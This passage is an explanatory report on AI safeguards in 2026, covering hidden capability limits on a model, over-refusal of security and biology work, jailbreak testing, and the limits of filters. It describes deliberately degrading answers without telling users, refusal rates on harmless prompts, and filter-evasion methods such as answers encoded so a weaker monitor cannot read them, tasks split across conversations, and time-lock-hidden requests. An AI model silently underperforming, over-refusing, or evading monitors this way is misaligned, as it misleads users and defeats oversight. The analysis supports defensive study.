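The first version of the system card also described safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI models, for example by building pre-training systems or designing AI chips. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and the user would not know. The original wording, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's activations, and fine-tuning a small number of weights.

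Many AI researchers and developers objected. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards would affect 0.03% of developers, but argues that ordinary companies now train models too. Ready, for example, had trained a ranking model for a small travel app. A developer doing such work who got a bad answer could not tell whether Fable had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden limit had taken effect.

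In the Interconnects article, Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, even if they were frustrating. Lambert objected to making a model less capable without telling the user, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research too.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 11 June, two days after the launch, and apologised. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that hiding the safeguards let it release the model sooner. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and produce very few false positives. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

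The explanation describes a real trade-off, since a hidden safeguard, like Claude's silent self-assessment, gives attackers little feedback. But unlike self-assessment, which leaves the answer unchanged, the hidden safeguards made the answer worse. Users also couldn't report mistakes made by safeguards they couldn't see, so outsiders had no good way to check the claim of very few false positives. By Anthropic's reasoning, the visible version probably flags more harmless work, but users know when to rephrase a request or use another model.

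### Mistakes and deliberate blocks

Security professionals also complained about the visible classifiers. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that many users considered the safeguards too broad, but said that caution allowed it to release the model's other abilities sooner.

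Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a dispute with the US government had taken it offline. Its new classifier initially flagged harmless coding and debugging more often than before. Anthropic then published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
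| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The categories show that many complaints were not about classifier errors. Anthropic acknowledges that high-risk dual-use tasks are part of security professionals' daily work. A penetration tester hired to break into a client's network may send the same request as a criminal, so a classifier that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. When it blocks the tester, it applies Anthropic's policy correctly. A more accurate classifier would help the person who is debugging but not the tester, who needs a different policy or a way to prove their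 identity.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it then rewrote the classifier's constitution, with advice from experts, to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which an Opus model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

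In September, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 in its coding tool, Claude Code. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Neither percentage measures how many false positives remain, and the announcements give no recall figures, so readers can't tell whether the classifiers now miss more harmful requests.

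Like the Fable models, Claude Opus 5 uses a fallback. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it sends flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 did.

### Verified access for professionals

Anthropic runs two programmes for people whose legitimate work the classifiers block. The Cyber Verification Program gives approved users access to certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. In September, the life sciences programme had only its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

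Verification can also burden legitimate users. In November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described how Claude Code found a security flaw in the blogger's own product, but its safeguards stopped it during the repair, which required changing one line. Applying for an exemption meant waiting several business days, submitting an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The blogger used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

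Anthropic classifies fixing a known flaw as benign, so this block looks like a mistake. But the blogger also wanted to adapt published exploit code to test the product, which is closer to the high-risk category.

The post argues that such blocks hinder defenders while criminals simply use models without safeguards. This argument is strong where open models can already do the task, as GLM 5.3 did here, but weaker for abilities that only the most advanced models have. In its July policy, Anthropic tries to set the threshold at roughly this point by blocking searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and the threshold will have to change as open models improve.

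### Over-refusal measurements from 2026

A low refusal rate on XSTest, an older test of over-refusal, is weak evidence that a model rarely refuses harmless requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look unsafe.

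Results vary even more in specialist subjects. In May, Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in groups of three, with the same kind of task but a different protein in each prompt. In one group, the prompts asked for a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, a protein from tuberculosis bacteria, or a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

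A high refusal rate did not mean that a model was good at recognising risk. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, which here compares refusals of the riskiest prompts with refusals of the benign ones:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refused 95% of the dual-use prompts and 92% of the benign ones would score only 0.03. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting better at detecting dual-use prompts. In a smaller follow-up test, it refused 91.7% of the benign prompts.

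J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable, since a molecule that binds to a toxin could be part of a treatment. Counting only refusals also misses partial help, and nine of 18 models often gave hedged but useful answers to these prompts.

Models also over-refuse requests that involve no dangerous knowledge. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, even when there was no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reasons the rule might not deserve obedience, but they usually declined anyway. Adjusting a classifier's threshold would not fix refusals that come from the model's own training.

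## Outside tests and theoretical limits

A developer that tests its own safeguard chooses the attacks, the grading rule and when to stop, so governments and customers who rely on the safeguard need evidence from people who did not build it. Outside testers now provide some of this evidence. Theorists have also studied what a filter cannot guarantee, however well its developer trains it.

### Why fixed test sets overstate protection

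OpenAI reports that, in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on those attacks, but the figure is an average, and an attacker can keep using whichever attack works best. If a safeguard always stops 99 of the 100 jailbreaks in a test set and never stops the other one, it scores 99%, but anyone who knows that jailbreak succeeds every time.

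A fixed test set also becomes less informative as developers train against it, because a safeguard's score can rise even if the safeguard is no better at stopping new attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier testing, and new rounds of automated red-teaming. The regression tests check that old fixes still work, but finding unfixed weaknesses requires new attacks.

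Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI models, keeps its prompts secret so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Neon and a 51% chance against Astra.

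FAR.AI tested four models in July using software that automatically recombined the building blocks of known jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the software found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for less than $300 per model, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6. The two groups may have tested different versions of the safeguards, but the results suggest that a safeguard can withstand a very large automated search and still fail against specialists.

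### How long expert attackers need

AISI measures how long its experts take to break a safeguard. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards, so these jailbreaks degraded the answers less than the two that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4.

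The table also includes figures from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's red-team lead, and from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

| System | Type of harm | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems released six months apart | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two systems | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| Model described in *State of Jailbreaks* | Biological | About 5 hours |
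| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, reported in May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |

The earlier of the two leading systems took ten minutes to break because a publicly known jailbreak worked on it. The later one took about 40 times as long because it required a new jailbreak. The longer time measures the effort of finding a jailbreak. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, other people can use it much more quickly.

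The third and fourth rows show how uneven protection can be within a single model. Some classifiers cover only one subject, such as biological weapons. AISI also suggests that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block more without inconveniencing many people.

More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. Across the models in one public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the variation in robustness to how much work developers put into their defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitor is weaker, because the attacker and the model may be able to communicate in a language or code that the monitor does not understand.

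Expert hours are also a less useful measure if attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, because computing power could then replace some of the expert time. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Fable 5 did better before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This limits how common such jailbreaks can be but does not rule them out. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate and find none in 3,000 hours, the rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 public contest spent more than that,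 about 3,700 hours, in one week. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Expert attacks take too long to be a practical way of comparing dozens of models. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that covers 56 models. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), each score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm, so a model cannot do well just by refusing anything on a sensitive subject. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, unlike the F1 score that Mu and colleagues used.

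The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. It covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they reveal little about the borderline requests behind many of the complaints about Fable 5. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks later, but for now a high score is weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

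Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, so a safety classifier can contribute to the score. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker would. A closed model may outscore an open one because of its classifier, even if their refusal training is equally good. It therefore helps that Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the provider's API.

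Weidener and colleagues looked for the same distinction in their tests of protein-design prompts. The odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as elsewhere. If other models refused 20% of prompts, for example, this ratio would imply a refusal rate of 84% through Anthropic's API. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 77.6 after accounting for repeated tests of the same model.

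Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' access route rather than their weights. They cite the fact that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code, which suggests a few standard messages instead of case-by-case reasoning. This is not conclusive, because refusal training can also teach a model to repeat a standard message. A clearer test would run the same model with and without the provider's filter, but usually only the provider can do that.

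### Harm assembled from harmless parts

Testing can reveal jailbreaks but can't prove that none remain. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) concluded that a filter would have to severely limit what the model can do to guarantee that a user gets no forbidden content.

One of their arguments is that a user can have the model hide harmful answers in a code. Suppose a model can give only three answers: A and B, which are harmless, and C, which is harmful. The user tells the model to swap A and C, so it writes A in place of C. A filter that checks only the written answer cannot detect the swap. To be certain of stopping C, it must also block A and, by the same argument, B. It must therefore block everything or accept that harmful content may get through. Glukhov and colleagues prove this for any collection of answers up to a fixed length.

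The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the user may know how to decode the output when the filter does not. Real models make mistakes with complicated codes, although being able to run software can help them. The proof also covers only filters that judge the output alone, so it does not directly apply to an exchange classifier.

Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to prompts that contain programs. The theorem implies that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permissible. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A filter also does not have to decide every case correctly. It can block any program it cannot understand, though this increases over-refusal.

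Their other argument is harder to answer because it holds even if the filter judges every conversation perfectly. In what they call a mosaic prompt, a user divides a harmful task into harmless parts, asks for each part in a separate conversation, and puts the answers together. A malicious program, for example, may consist of functions that are each harmless, so the filter has no reason to block any of them. In the *AgentHazard* tests, guards struggled even when they could see all the parts together.

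The user must know how to divide the task and combine the answers, or be able to learn this from the model. The argument therefore applies more to skilled attackers than to the non-experts Sharma and colleagues had in mind. It rules out a guarantee from any filter that judges conversations one at a time, unless the model is restricted so much that it loses most of its usefulness.

It does not rule out defences that look at more than one conversation. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem and using access controls and user monitoring. OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations. An attacker can still spread the parts over several accounts or companies, so that no single developer sees them all.

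### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companion classifiers are usually smaller than the main model to save computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could in principle exploit that difference.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way to hide a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a certain amount of computation. One design starts with a number, squares it repeatedly, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by N, the product of two secret prime numbers. With N = 77 (7 × 11), a starting number of 2 and ten squarings, the results are

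4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2^4 is 16, the same result. With very large primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut is still quick, but researchers believe that anyone without the primes has to do every squaring in order.

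Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle and hides it in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model can do enough computation to open the puzzle, but the filter cannot.

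This rules out a prompt filter that uses little compute and is guaranteed to work for every possible model. It does not show that any particular commercial model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues constructed the model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. AISI warns of a more practical version of the same problem, in which a weaker monitor cannot read coded messages.

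A developer could respond by checking the output, where the harmful content may be in plain text. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their second main result covers harm that is hard to recognise, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They prove that for every model there is a second model, about as fast, whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even for a filter with more computation than the model.

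The second result also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter cannot directly look up whether an output is harmful. It is therefore a weak objection to a classifier that looks for recognisable weapons instructions, but a stronger one to relying on filters to control a highly capable model that its developer does not trust.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot guarantee safety. They also note that a developer using a filter as capable as the model would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Their conclusion does not cover probes, because probes read the model's activations, which may reflect computation that a smaller filter could not do. That does not make probes reliable, and Google's probes missed many rewritten attacks.

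### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether a single jailbreak justified withdrawing a model. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. PBS reported that this alarmed people in the White House, who acted very quickly. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the threat.

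Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It suspected that no developer could currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and said that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by leading developers.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with the findings. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask, and that AI models need to be able to answer them. Another person familiar with the matter described the order as "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official told Axios that the government did not view other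 models as national security threats.

Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the researchers may not have obtained everything it could get the model to produce.

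The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. The same week, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools;
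- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack;
- how easily others can find or obtain it.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the partners also want a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. A shared scale would make results easier to compare, but outsiders would still need to check the scores because some of the companies drafting it develop models it would cover. Anthropic has promised designated government partners earlier access to its models and their safeguards so they can run their own tests before release.

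The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model might still give some information, but too little detail to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

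The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. According to Anthropic, the gap had exposed only routine defensive work, but closing it meant more false alarms for users doing harmless coding.

### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could replace Fable 5's classifier because the model runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Users of a hosted model like this cannot remove its checks. People who download an open-weight model choose what software to run around it, so they can leave out the companion classifier, the probe and any later review. The developer cannot ban these users or fix a jailbreak in copies they already have.

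The effects of refusal training are stored in a model's weights, but users can remove them too, as Qi and colleagues did by fine-tuning Llama 2. AISI says that basic techniques can do this cheaply. A company that offers an open-weight model through its own service can still protect that service with a classifier, but an attacker can run another copy without one.

Safeguards on hosted models may still delay misuse if open models lack the same abilities. In July 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before attackers can make practical use of a new ability. Defenders can use this time to fix vulnerabilities and prepare for attacks, but it shrinks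 as the gap narrows.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights by removing it from the pre-training data. Unlike a classifier, this protection remains in every downloaded copy. In October 2026, AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning. Someone with suitable data may be able to train the missing ability back in.
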